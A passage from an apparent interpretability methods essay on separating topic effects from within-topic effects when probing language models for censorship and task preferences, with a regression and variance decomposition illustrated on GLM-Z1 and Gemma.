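Simply making the clusters smaller would have the opposite effect, since a small cluster is more likely to contain a single grade. Closer matching also has a limit, because two questions that share every aspect of their subject also share its sensitivity. Reporting the difference at several levels of matching is therefore more informative than looking for a single correct level. For example, queries could be compared against all administrative queries, against those about the same illness, and against those about the same operation.

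Manipulation works for properties that depend on how the model treats a subject, such as liking or censoring it. It can't change a property of the subject itself. For example, no instruction can make fertility an administrative matter. Researchers might be able to manipulate censorship by changing the language of the question. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's political questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Comparing activations on the same question in both languages would hold the subject constant. However, translating any question changes the activations, so the researcher would have to subtract the change measured on questions the model answers in both languages.

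Intervening on activations also keeps the tasks constant. In Gemma, the later preference paper added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Over the range of strengths tested, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. This shows that the direction influences choice, but not that it represents liking, because a direction that made any task look more like mathematics could also make Gemma choose that task more often.

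If a property varies both between and within topics, and manipulating it is impossible, a regression can keep the two kinds of variation apart:

utility = constant + b₁ × (score − topic's mean score) + b₂ × (topic's mean score)

The coefficient b₁ compares tasks on the same topic, so topic baselines can't affect it. The coefficient b₂ compares topics, so it combines the property's effect with the effects of everything else that differs between them. When the topic defines the property, tasks on the same topic don't vary in it, and only b₂ can be estimated.

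A single correlation over all tasks hides this distinction. If topic accounts for the same share B of the variance in scores and in utilities, then:

overall correlation = B × (correlation between topic means) + (1 − B) × (correlation within topics)

The later preference paper reports a correlation of 0.83 for Gemma on held-out topics, pooling predictions across all 14 topics. If B is 0.7, this result could come from a correlation of 0.83 both between and within topics, or from a perfect correlation between topic means and a correlation of only 0.44 within topics. In the second case, the probe would correctly identify which topics Gemma likes but would often be wrong about which of two mathematics problems Gemma prefers.
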